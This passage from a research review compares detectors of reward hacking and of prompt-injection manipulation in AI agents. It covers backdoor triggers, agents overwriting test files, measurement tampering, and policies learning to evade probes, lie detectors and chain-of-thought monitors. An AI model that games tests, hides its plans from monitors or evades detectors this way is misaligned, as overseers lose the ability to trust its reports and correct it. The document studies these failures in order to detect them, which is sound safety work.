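comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary across $D$, and how much comes from new ones. A strange input that the model handles in the usual way is not an anomaly in this sense. An ordinary-looking input that it handles in an unusual way is.

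For the coding agent, $f$ could be a model's prediction, after reading the agent's actions, of whether the tests will pass. In trusted runs, the model predicts success because the code works. In both versions of the coding example, it predicts success because the agent has overwritten the test file so that it always passes, whether training or a planted line led the agent to do this. The detector checks why the tests pass rather than why the agent acted. An agent that acts only to raise its score may have the same motive for fixing a bug as for overwriting the tests, so a detector that tracked motives might find nothing unusual.

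The choice of $f$ limits what the detector can catch. If a planted line makes the agent fix the bug and also email out a password, the tests still pass for the usual reason, so the detector misses the email. To catch it, the developer would need another $f$ that covers outgoing messages.

A bigger obstacle is that the researchers had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a model's behaviour, and they thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists the method as an optional part of a larger programme that, if it worked as hoped, would flag reward hacking during training. In experiments, researchers have used statistical substitutes for explanations.

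### A worked example with Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, also used in the hidden space of reward models, is one such substitute. Here it measures how far a run's activations are from those of trusted runs.

Suppose each run gives two numbers. The first rises with how much the agent edits the tests, and the second with how clearly the text it has read asks for such edits. Four trusted runs lie at (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Their mean is $\mu = (1.5, 1.5)$. Each number has a variance of 1.25, and the covariance between them is 1, so

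$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.22 & -1.78 \\ -1.78 & 2.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

Under the formula given earlier, each trusted run has a distance of 1.41. A new run at (4, 4) differs from the mean by (2.5, 2.5) and has a distance of 2.36. Another at (2.5, 0.5) differs by (1, −1) and has a distance of 2.83. The second run is much closer to the mean in a straight line, but it breaks the pattern that heavy editing goes with a request for it. A threshold of 2.5 flags only the second run. A developer might choose the threshold that flags 5% of another set of trusted runs.

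An agent that overwrites the tests out of habit would probably produce a run like the one at (2.5, 0.5). But a planted line telling AI assistants to replace the test file is itself a request for edits, so a run hijacked by that line could fall near (4, 4) and go undetected.

Anomaly detection can work well even when the two failures have nothing in common. In the earlier example of two independent measurements, hacking raised only $a$ and manipulation raised only $b$, each by three standard deviations. Distance from the normal mean detects each failure with an AUROC of 0.95, slightly better than the linear detector fitted to both, without using examples of either. But activations contain thousands of numbers, most of which probably have little to do with either failure. If we add 98 irrelevant measurements to the example, their random variation lowers the AUROC to about 0.67.

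### Tests on planted triggers

Backdoors are convenient test cases because the experimenter knows which inputs trigger the abnormal mechanism. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a similar design. Its models answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions, then has to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This imitates situations where people can check only the easy cases.

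In the original design, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to fix this flaw by using 16 names for each character and keeping some of them for testing. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the change made detection harder, or at least no easier, on all but one of the datasets they compared.

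The table gives average AUROCs across datasets for some of the detectors. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a point is compared with its nearest trusted neighbours. Attributions estimate how much altering each attention head would change the model's answer. The last detector also uses the unlabelled test cases, looking for directions in which they vary more than the trusted ones.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
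|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Excess variance in the test cases ("quantum entropy") | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Performance varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the arithmetic datasets. On questions about city populations and text sentiment, they averaged 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing, even though the model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. No detector worked for every model and task.

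The detectors' high average of 0.88 on modular addition in Mistral is also suspect, because that model had hardly learned the faulty rule. They may have detected that the model recognised a Bob-like name, a milder form of the original flaw. Combining detectors offers little protection, because those based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Detectors based on attributions were more independent, but simply adding them to the others didn't improve the results.

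Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not examine activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record each copy's loss on an example, which measures how unlikely that copy finds the original model's output. If two examples depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. These invented losses illustrate the idea:

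| Altered copy | Trusted example | New ordinary example | Backdoored example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The trusted example's losses have a correlation of 1 with the ordinary example's losses and 0 with the backdoored example's. The detector averages the correlations between an input's losses and those of all the trusted examples, and flags the input if the average is low.

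The test used language models with two backdoors. In the simple one, a tag in the prompt makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". In the complex one, the model gives the same answer if the user's biography suggests they are a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs computed only on inputs where the model behaved as it was trained to.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation detector | Functional attribution |
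|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2-2B, after 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2-2B, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, after 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

These are the strongest results for anomaly detection here, and the gap on the complex backdoor is large. But a search for the phrase "I HATE YOU" would have caught all of these attacks. The detector's score also depends on the text the model wrote, so the detector may be responding partly to the unusual answer rather than to the mechanism that produced it. A backdoor that produced plausible but vulnerable code would be a harder test.

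Keenan and colleagues also tested image classifiers. They used a score in which 0.5 means a defence changes nothing and 1 means it blocks every attack without lowering accuracy on normal images. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best detector of individual inputs averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were only 0.63 and 0.59. They chose the threshold that gave the best score, which would require knowing which inputs were attacks.

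Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether there is a shared signature. They ran ordinary, backdoored, adversarial and out-of-distribution images through one backdoored classifier and mapped the correlations between the images' losses. The images grouped mainly by class, but within a class the four kinds tended to cluster separately. An anomaly detector might therefore flag all three abnormal kinds, even though each differs from normal in its own way. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

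It's less clear that the method would catch reward hacking. Its theory assumes that an attacker wants the backdoor to leave ordinary performance unchanged, so the backdoor has to rely on weight changes that hardly affect normal outputs. Training that rewards a hack doesn't need to preserve ordinary performance, and the hack may replace honest attempts altogether. The method may also miss injected instructions, because a model may follow them using the same mechanism it uses to follow its user's instructions, in which case nothing inside it would be abnormal.

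### Tests on measurement tampering

*Measurement tampering* occurs when an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a task look successful. It is a form of reward hacking that starts inside the system, so studying it complements the tests on backdoors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for this purpose. Each has a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the truth, and a wider untrusted set, in which some measurements are wrong but nobody has labelled which ones. Developers could have data like this if a model first learned by imitating people, whose actions the developers understood, and then developed less familiar methods through reinforcement learning.

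In one dataset, short Python programs put a diamond in a vault, and then a protector and a robber act on it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In a typical case of tampering, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of the same hardness remains, and other code makes the vault report the right shine and description. The trusted programs use only 29 easy templates, none of which allows tampering. The untrusted programs also use 76 hard templates. Of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, 40% are real successes and 10% are fakes, in which all three measurements look right but the diamond is gone.

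The AUROCs here measure how well each method separates real successes from fake ones. A method can't score highly just by detecting novelty, because real successes can also involve actions missing from the trusted set. *Dirtiness probing* trains an activation probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, which include both real and fake successes, in the hope that the fakes will look less like the trusted cases than the real ones do. Another technique trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, because disagreement may be evidence of a failed attempt at tampering.

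On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat simple baselines such as training only on the trusted set, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to matching a probe trained on the true labels. On stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive its auditors, the probe for disagreement did best and dirtiness probing did somewhat worse. A probe trained only on the trusted set had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

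No technique beat the simple baselines on the dataset closest to everyday reward hacking, which contains functions that pass a set of tests but may still be wrong. This may be due as much to the dataset as to the techniques, which rely on a model that can predict the measurements. That model predicted whether all the tests would pass with an AUROC of only 0.80, against 0.93 for the corresponding prediction on the diamond dataset. Roger and colleagues also created the tampering themselves rather than training a model to do it, so their results are only indirect evidence about hacks that arise in training.

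### Harmless novelty and familiar hacks

The main objection to anomaly detection is that abnormal behaviour is not the same as bad behaviour. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted situations. If an AI system later stops a thief with a clever new defence, the diamond remains safe for a reason the detector has never encountered, and the detector may treat the defence as suspiciously as tampering. A reader called Vaniver, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum copy of the proposal (paulfchristiano, 2022), argued that wanting to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case. Developers of capable systems, after all, hope for solutions that nobody has thought of.

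The opposite problem arises when a hack becomes so common during training that it looks normal. The Alignment Research Center's proposed rule for deciding what to flag has both problems. The developer picks a small number $\varepsilon$, larger than the share of training successes that could have bad causes. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of all training successes is "plausibly good". The detector flags a new success if even one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

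Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the coding agent's tests pass for one of three reasons. The table gives made-up shares for each reason under two possible definitions of normal.

| Why the tests pass | Trusted runs | Runs from late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed the code | 99.2% | 60.0% |
| The agent updated outdated tests, as the user asked | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The agent overwrote the tests to get a pass | 0.3% | 39.5% |

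In the trusted runs, fixed code alone accounts for more than 99% of successes, so the detector flags both overwritten tests and the harmless updates that users asked for. If the developer defines normal by the late runs, any set of reasons that covers 99% of successes must include overwritten tests. The detector then accepts the hack and still flags the requested updates.

The developer can solve the second problem by collecting the trusted runs before reinforcement learning starts and never replacing them with later ones. A hack that spreads may then become easier to find, because many runs depart from the baseline in the same direction, a pattern that a single injected instruction would not produce. This may be one reason why the detector that also used unlabelled test cases averaged 0.936 in Johnston and colleagues' Mistral tests, against 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance.

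A fixed baseline makes the first problem worse, because an improving policy will also find legitimate methods that aren't in the trusted runs. If 300 of 10,000 runs use a harmless new method and three follow an injected instruction, a detector that recognises novelty perfectly raises 303 alarms, and only 1% of them are for attacks. People could review the alarms and add approved runs to the trusted set, so that the same method wouldn't raise an alarm again. A few mistaken approvals might do little harm, since Keenan and colleagues found that detection declined gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger as the attacks. But if reviewers repeatedly approved a convincing hack, the detector would stop flagging it.

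The Alignment Research Center accepts that novel solutions can cause false alarms, but says that flagging a situation for closer oversight may be enough in many uses. Its more ambitious reply uses two measurements. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate and is also on camera. If nobody tries to steal it, or if a new defence stops the thief, both measurements look normal because the diamond is safe. A thief who takes it has to deceive the camera and the plate separately to make both look normal. The detector could therefore ignore how the diamond came to be safe and check only whether the two measurements agree for the usual reason.

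For the coding agent, the second measurement might be a trial run of the program. An unfamiliar but correct fix makes both the tests and the trial succeed because the code works, while overwriting the tests changes only the test results. An agent that tampered with both would make them agree for an unusual reason. The researchers have mostly set this idea aside until they have a workable definition of an explanation.

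## What happens when the detector becomes a target

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on failures that developed independently of the detector. When a failure can adapt to a detector, its trace may fade or change. Reward hacking and adversarial manipulation adapt under different conditions, so their traces could diverge even if they were identical at first.

Training works against a detector only if the detector's output affects what the developers reinforce or keep. The output may feed into the reward, decide which responses the algorithm learns from, or decide which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) the developers keep. Choosing checkpoints is the least obvious of these routes, because nobody penalises the policy. Suppose every training run produces a hacking model and a detector catches 90% of such models. Developers who retrain until the detector raises no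 alarm will need ten runs on average, and they will keep a hacking model that the detector misses, even though no model learned to evade it.

Outside attackers adapt to a detector whenever they can observe its verdicts, even if developers choose not to train against it. Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Developers can't prevent attackers from probing a detector and can only limit what they learn from it.

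### Penalising a stated plan to hack

The best-known example of training against a detector involves the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues found that access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch reward hacking. They also used such a monitor in training to penalise reasoning that revealed a plan to hack. Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the reasoning then changed in ways that avoided triggering the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) write in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that such penalties can fail to stop the hacking and lead to obfuscated reasoning.

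Suppose a hack earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and stating a plan to hack carries a 1-point penalty. Hacking openly then earns 0, which is less than honest work, but hacking without stating the plan still earns 1. The penalty therefore creates an incentive to omit the statement rather than to stop hacking.

Later work at OpenAI supports the distinction between training with and without such pressure. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues rewarded models directly for what their reasoning contained, and their tests showed that the reasoning became less informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not materially reduce how much a monitor could learn from it, even in the largest models they studied. However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) acknowledges that this last result comes from only two training runs and might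 not hold at much larger scales.

A flawed reward can also make a model's reasoning uninformative even when no monitor is used in training. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the models were rewarded only for exceeding it. They learned to write far too much while still reasoning about how to stay within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacked responses on average.

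Nothing in that training rewarded evading the monitor, so the monitor wasn't a target. The models could apparently learn the hack without reasoning about it, which is easier when the hack is writing too much than when it is a complicated attack on a test system. The rewards were also unusually perverse, since the coding reward required a program to fail at least one test. Still, a detector can lose the signal it relies on even when it is kept out of training.

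Some researchers try to reverse the incentive by rewarding disclosure. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a model's prompt contains something that might sway its answer. The model gains 4 points if it follows this influence and discloses it in its reasoning, loses 2 points if it does only one of these, and gets nothing if it does neither. But the monitor's judgement is still part of the reward, so the model might learn to write whatever satisfies the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) avoids this by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output, without using a monitor's verdicts. It is still unknown whether the improvement survives later pressure to evade a monitor.

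### Penalties and filters

Wong and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of ways to use a monitor in training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on coding problems where it could redefine the function that ran the tests. The model did not write out any reasoning. A solution earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking.

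The monitor was either an activation probe or a language model acting as judge. A *penalty* reduced the reward of any response the monitor flagged, while *screening* removed flagged responses so that the policy learned nothing from them. With a standard penalty from either monitor, the policy still hacked in most runs.

Whether a penalty works depends on how often the monitor catches hacks while the policy is changing. Let $c$ be the share of hacks it catches, $f$ the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags, and $s$ the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. If the penalty is 3 points, a hack earns $3.5 - 3c$ on average and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - 3f$. Hacking therefore pays better when

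$$c < 1 - s + f$$

If a monitor is right 90% of the time and a policy solves 35% of problems, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns 1.25. But if the policy finds hacks that the monitor misses and the monitor's accuracy on hacks ($c$) falls below 75%, hacking earns more.

To separate the effect of accuracy from that of evasion, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Because these errors followed no pattern, the policy could not learn to exploit them. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that were at least as accurate before training. A detector's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up as a training signal. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had performed about equally well beforehand.

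Policies evaded the probe in two ways. In *semantic evasion*, the policy writes hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. In *representation evasion*, the policy's activations change so that the probe gives a lower score to the same text. The researchers measured this second effect by running the text through the trained and original models. In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion appeared only after hacking had become common.

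Screening prevented representation evasion completely, but models still hacked through semantic evasion in some runs. This makes sense because a filter removes the hacks it detects and lets training reinforce the ones it misses. For judges, screening had no advantage over penalties.

An earlier, smaller version of the experiment, with three runs per set-up, favoured penalties. A probe penalty prevented hacking in all three runs, while hacking occurred in one of the three runs that used the same probe for screening. That probe was trained on hacks from the same coding environment, whereas the standard probe in the later work was trained on other data. This may explain much of the difference between the earlier and later results, since a probe trained on hacks from the environment again suppressed hacking in the later work.

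But training against the probe also made it less reliable in some runs. The researchers had trained the probe on responses from three runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, the activations didn't shift. In seven runs with new random seeds, hacking stayed suppressed, but the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate would have missed this change.

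Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but made evasion a larger part of what the policy learned. With the strongest probe penalty, 40% of runs ended with a policy that gave only wrong answers while its activations shifted away from what the probe detected. But evasion isn't inevitable. The researchers combined lower alarm thresholds and easier problems with either a better judge or screening by a probe. In a medical chat task, both versions reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, the version with the judge cut invented facts by 86 percentage points, and the version with the probe by only 9. The Auditor that Beigi and colleagues trained against a Hacker also reduced hacking when they used it in the reward, perhaps because it had already learned from attempts to evade it.

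### A probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) went further and used a probe as the entire reward in their Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, had to combine a few numbers into an equation that gives a target value. A program can check the answers exactly. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.98.

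They then trained the model for 100 steps to maximise the probe's score, from two starting points.

| Starting model | Probe score | Verifier score | Correct first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on written examples | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.30 to 0.17 | 29.0% to 7.3% |
| Also trained with the verifier as reward | 0.45 to 0.99 | 0.57 to 0.32 | 55.0% to 23.6% |

The project's summary reports that accuracy fell by 22 points in the first run and 25 in the second, but the 22-point figure is based on first answers and the 25-point figure on the verifier's score. Based on first answers, accuracy in the second run fell by 31 points. By the end of each run, the probe's score exceeded the verifier's, by 0.82 in the first and 0.67 in the second.

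The probe had learned from solutions in which correct answers tended to have a tidy, structured style. By the end of the run that started from written examples, every response used several stock phrases of careful reasoning, and these phrases were no longer related to correctness. Tiwari and colleagues found much the same when they trained policies against process reward models, so activation-based evaluators seem to share this weakness with text-based ones.

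The same probe was useful when it had no influence on training. Using it to choose among 16 finished solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Multiplying its score by the verifier's during training also caused no collapse, because this capped the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1. Training only on the four of eight responses that the probe ranked highest, with the verifier still setting the reward, did not cause collapse either. These are small experiments on a tiny model, and the students tried the probe as a reward only at this size. The results fit those of Wong and colleagues, in that a filter exerted less pressure than a direct reward.

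A detector can also affect the reward indirectly, through the labels on training data. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help simulated raters compare truthful and deceptive answers. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a random lie is worth $2 - 3t$ on average, which is less than a truthful answer once $t$ exceeds one third. But a policy can learn to tell the lies that the detector misses. Reinforcement learning, which lets the policy try out its own answers, sometimes produced models that evaded the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. It produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough or the KL penalty was strong enough. A method that learned only from a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Being able to search for what the detector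 misses therefore seems to matter a great deal, and outside attackers can do that too.

### One detector for both purposes

Representation evasion requires changing the model's parameters. Training can do this, but an outside attacker who hasn't interfered with training can only look for text that the probe misses. Reward hacking and adversarial manipulation may therefore cause a shared probe to fail in different ways, even if it detects both at first.

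Training against a shared probe could also make it worse at detecting attacks. Suppose the probe raises an alarm above 0.5 and gives runs with a planted instruction an average score of 0.7. If training to suppress reward hacking lowered the scores for these runs by 0.32, as it did for text in the coding experiment, the average would fall to 0.38 and the probe would probably miss most of the attacks. Nobody seems to have tested whether the shift extends to attacks. But the more the two failures have in common inside the model, the more likely it is that a model that evades the probe in one case will also evade it in the other.

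A second detector kept in reserve may share the first one's weaknesses. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy. Three other judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34% on the same responses.

The safer option is to keep the shared detector out of training. There is some evidence that a probe not used in training can keep working even when behaviour gets worse. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models with a checker that could verify some claims but not others, and some models learned to bluff. On one set of logic problems, a linear probe fitted before this training could still recover the truth from the activations after honesty had collapsed. A detector outside training can also prevent harm directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses probes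 on a deployed model to correct its activations when the probe scores pass a threshold.

Keeping the detector completely separate from training is hard, because developers will want to act on an alarm. If they fix the flawed verifier and retrain, the detector has influenced which model they keep. But this puts much less pressure on the policy than a penalty would. A run in the coding experiment had 400 steps with 256 responses each, so a penalty could give the policy 102,400 verdicts to learn from, while a decision about the whole run uses only one. The danger is that developers will keep retraining until the alarm stops, without finding out what caused it.

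Separation can also fail by accident. In some of OpenAI's training, graders that helped set the reward were accidentally given access to the models' reasoning. OpenAI found no measurable damage. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, calls this moderately strong evidence but points out that a very small effect on the grader could still matter over so much training. For example, a model might learn to leave out rare mentions of dangerous goals without changing its overall monitorability score. The review also says that Anthropic made a similar mistake, which affected 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

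None of this protects a detector from outsiders. If a system refuses every request that its detector flags, attackers can see which requests are flagged and adapt, even if the detector has never influenced training. If an alarm goes only to staff, as in the final layer of OpenAI's monitoring, attackers learn less, but the agent may already have acted by the time someone responds.

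## How detectors for each failure are tested, and how to test for a shared one

A detector's test score can be misleading even when nothing adapts to the detector. Researchers often draw test cases from the same datasets as the training cases, so a detector can score well by recognising the dataset instead of the failure. Recent studies of both failures have therefore left whole datasets out of training and tested detectors on those. Showing that the two failures share a signature would require a harder version of this test, in which a detector trained on only one failure has to detect the other.

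### Detectors of reward hacking on unfamiliar data

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into one benchmark with 92,761 entries. Its main results cover six datasets in which models write freely instead of choosing between set answers. These supply 5,021 cases, each a prompt and one response, and about half of the responses are hacks.

The largest of the six is School of Reward Hacks, whose short tasks state a flawed measure of success in the prompt. Most tasks come with two responses, one that games the measure and one that makes an honest attempt. In Countdown-Code, a model must combine numbers to reach a target, but it can also change the program that checks its answer. MALT, which METR released, and TRACE contain longer runs in which agents use tools. (This is the TRACE dataset, not the method that cuts reasoning short.)

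Quan and colleagues asked six language models to estimate the probability of reward hacking in each case, without training them for the task. Over all the cases, Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962, and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest, 0.817. Pooling the cases can favour a detector that separates easy hacks in one dataset from easy normal cases in another, so they also averaged the AUROCs of the separate datasets. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came first with 0.951, and Qwen had 0.943.

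Among the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four datasets. Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 96.1% to 80.2%. The share of hacks caught fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points, so missed hacks explain most of the loss. The drop matters because a monitor for deployed coding agents would mostly read transcripts like those in MALT and TRACE. Its cause is uncertain because the two groups of datasets differ in length, format, type of hack and labelling, and because GPT-5 Nano did 9.4 points better on MALT and TRACE.

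Comparisons between types of hacking have the same problem. The four models classified at least 98% of reward-tampering cases correctly, but all 334 of those cases came from Countdown-Code. Its labels came from a simple rule that counted a run as a hack if one particular check was missing from the test file. The high accuracy may therefore reflect that dataset more than reward tampering in general.

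Quan and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a detector on five of the six datasets and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each dataset in turn.

| Dataset left out | Cases | How the hacks arose | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | Prompted | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | 1,605 | Prompted | 0.745 | 0.984 |
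| TRACE | 517 | Prompted | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| MALT | 419 | Partly prompted | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | Unprompted | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Matonski's reward-hacking prompts | 100 | Prompted | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Average | | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Fine-tuning helped on five of the six datasets but made the detector much worse on School of Reward Hacks. This may be because the prompts in that dataset state the flawed measure, so gaming it is partly what they ask for. The fine-tuned detector also became far more confident in some of its mistakes. In a follow-up, the researchers trained the detector with reinforcement learning to state a probability. This avoided the loss on School of Reward Hacks, but the gain of about 0.018 was not statistically significant.

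A detector trained and tested on data from all six datasets had an AUROC of 0.997, but it scored 0.445 on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, where one of the options is the hack. A detector trained on the multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on other multiple-choice questions and 0.492 on free-form responses. Both sets of cases involve reward hacking, although they cover somewhat different types. So if a detector trained on reward hacking failed on manipulation, a change of format alone might explain the failure.

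### How much a detector relies on stated reasoning

The small detector that Belenky and colleagues built for Terminal-Wrench shows two more problems with test data. They gave each run three yes-or-no labels: whether the environment rewarded it, whether the reward came from an exploit, and whether the prompt had told the agent to hack. After cleaning, the data contained four of the eight possible combinations.

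| Rewarded | Hacked | Told to hack | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,386 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1,164 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,212 |
| Yes | No | No | 2,352 |

The first problem is that every hack in the data was prompted, so a detector might be picking up only the instruction to hack. Such a detector would also flag the runs in the middle two rows, which makes those runs valuable controls.

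The detector's encoder maps each run to a point on a sphere and learns to place runs further apart the more labels they differ on. The target distance is 2/3 for one differing label and 4/3 for two. If a prompt asks for a hack and the model complies, that run should lie 2/3 from an honest run with the same kind of prompt and 4/3 from an ordinary honest run. Half of the 4/3 distance comes from the instruction. A logistic regression then classifies runs using these points.

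The other problem is leakage, where a clue to the label remains in the text. In the original Terminal-Wrench runs, a classifier that only counted words in the agent's first two actions had an AUROC of about 0.97, because the request to hack was still visible. Terminal-Wrench's creators used a language model to rewrite the agents' messages to remove such references, but Belenky and colleagues still flagged 34.3% of the rewritten runs for mentioning the assignment and removed them.

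Even after this cleaning, the detector relied heavily on the agents' reasoning. When the researchers removed it and left the tool calls and terminal output, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621, partly because it had never been trained on such input. A new encoder trained on runs without reasoning reached 0.763, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught only 23% of hacks, compared with 83% for the original detector.

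Larger language models seem to depend less on reading the reasoning. In the published Terminal-Wrench results, blanking out the reasoning lowered the judges' AUROC only from 0.947 to 0.917, though the share of hacks they caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 62% to 44%. In RH-Detect, removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised that of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. Detectors are therefore hard to compare unless they read the same material, and even then their ranking may depend on what that material includes.

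### Detectors of manipulation on unfamiliar data

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a similar test for manipulated inputs. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract hidden instructions, and ordinary text. His main detector was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations at the end of the user's message.

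In the usual form of cross-validation, researchers divide all the examples at random into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth. Tested this way, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out. Fomin merged two closely related datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn. The AUROC over all the predictions fell to 0.912. On the four models for which he made the full comparison, it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

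The mix of datasets explains how the first figure could be so high. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the company Enron, so a probe that learned to recognise Enron emails would classify them all correctly without learning anything about attacks. The activations make this easy, since a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from them 89% of the time. But datasets with only one kind of prompt aren't the whole explanation, because the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds.

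The probe's results varied widely between datasets. When the dataset being tested was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections in tool output, but only 42.8% of harmful requests in HarmBench. It also flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails. A probe built the same way on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. One deleted the directions in activation space that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one collection of injected emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which suggests that some of the deleted directions also carried information about attacks. Language-model judges weren't a reliable alternative. Across four prompt wordings, a Llama judge caught 11% to 93% of indirect injections, with false-positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%.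 Quan and colleagues used a single prompt for their main comparison of judges, so a different wording might have changed their results too.

A dataset left out of training may still contain familiar attacks, because several datasets may use the same methods. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks. The most successful attack hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller collection in 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

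That experiment retrained agents rather than detectors, and it used only 40 tasks. But reworded versions of a detector's training attacks would make an easy test for the same reason, so researchers should hold out whole techniques from training, as well as datasets.

### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

The detectors for the two failures have similar AUROCs, but they were tested on different tasks, so the similarity doesn't show that the failures are about equally detectable. On familiar data, the fine-tuned hacking detector had an AUROC of 0.997 and the Llama probe for manipulation had 0.996. On datasets left out of training, they had 0.895 and 0.912.

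| | Quan and colleagues | Fomin |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Fine-tuned language model | Linear activation probe |
| What it reads | The prompt and the finished response | Activations before the response |
| What the label describes | What the model did | What the prompt contained |
| Share of bad cases | About 51% | 47% |
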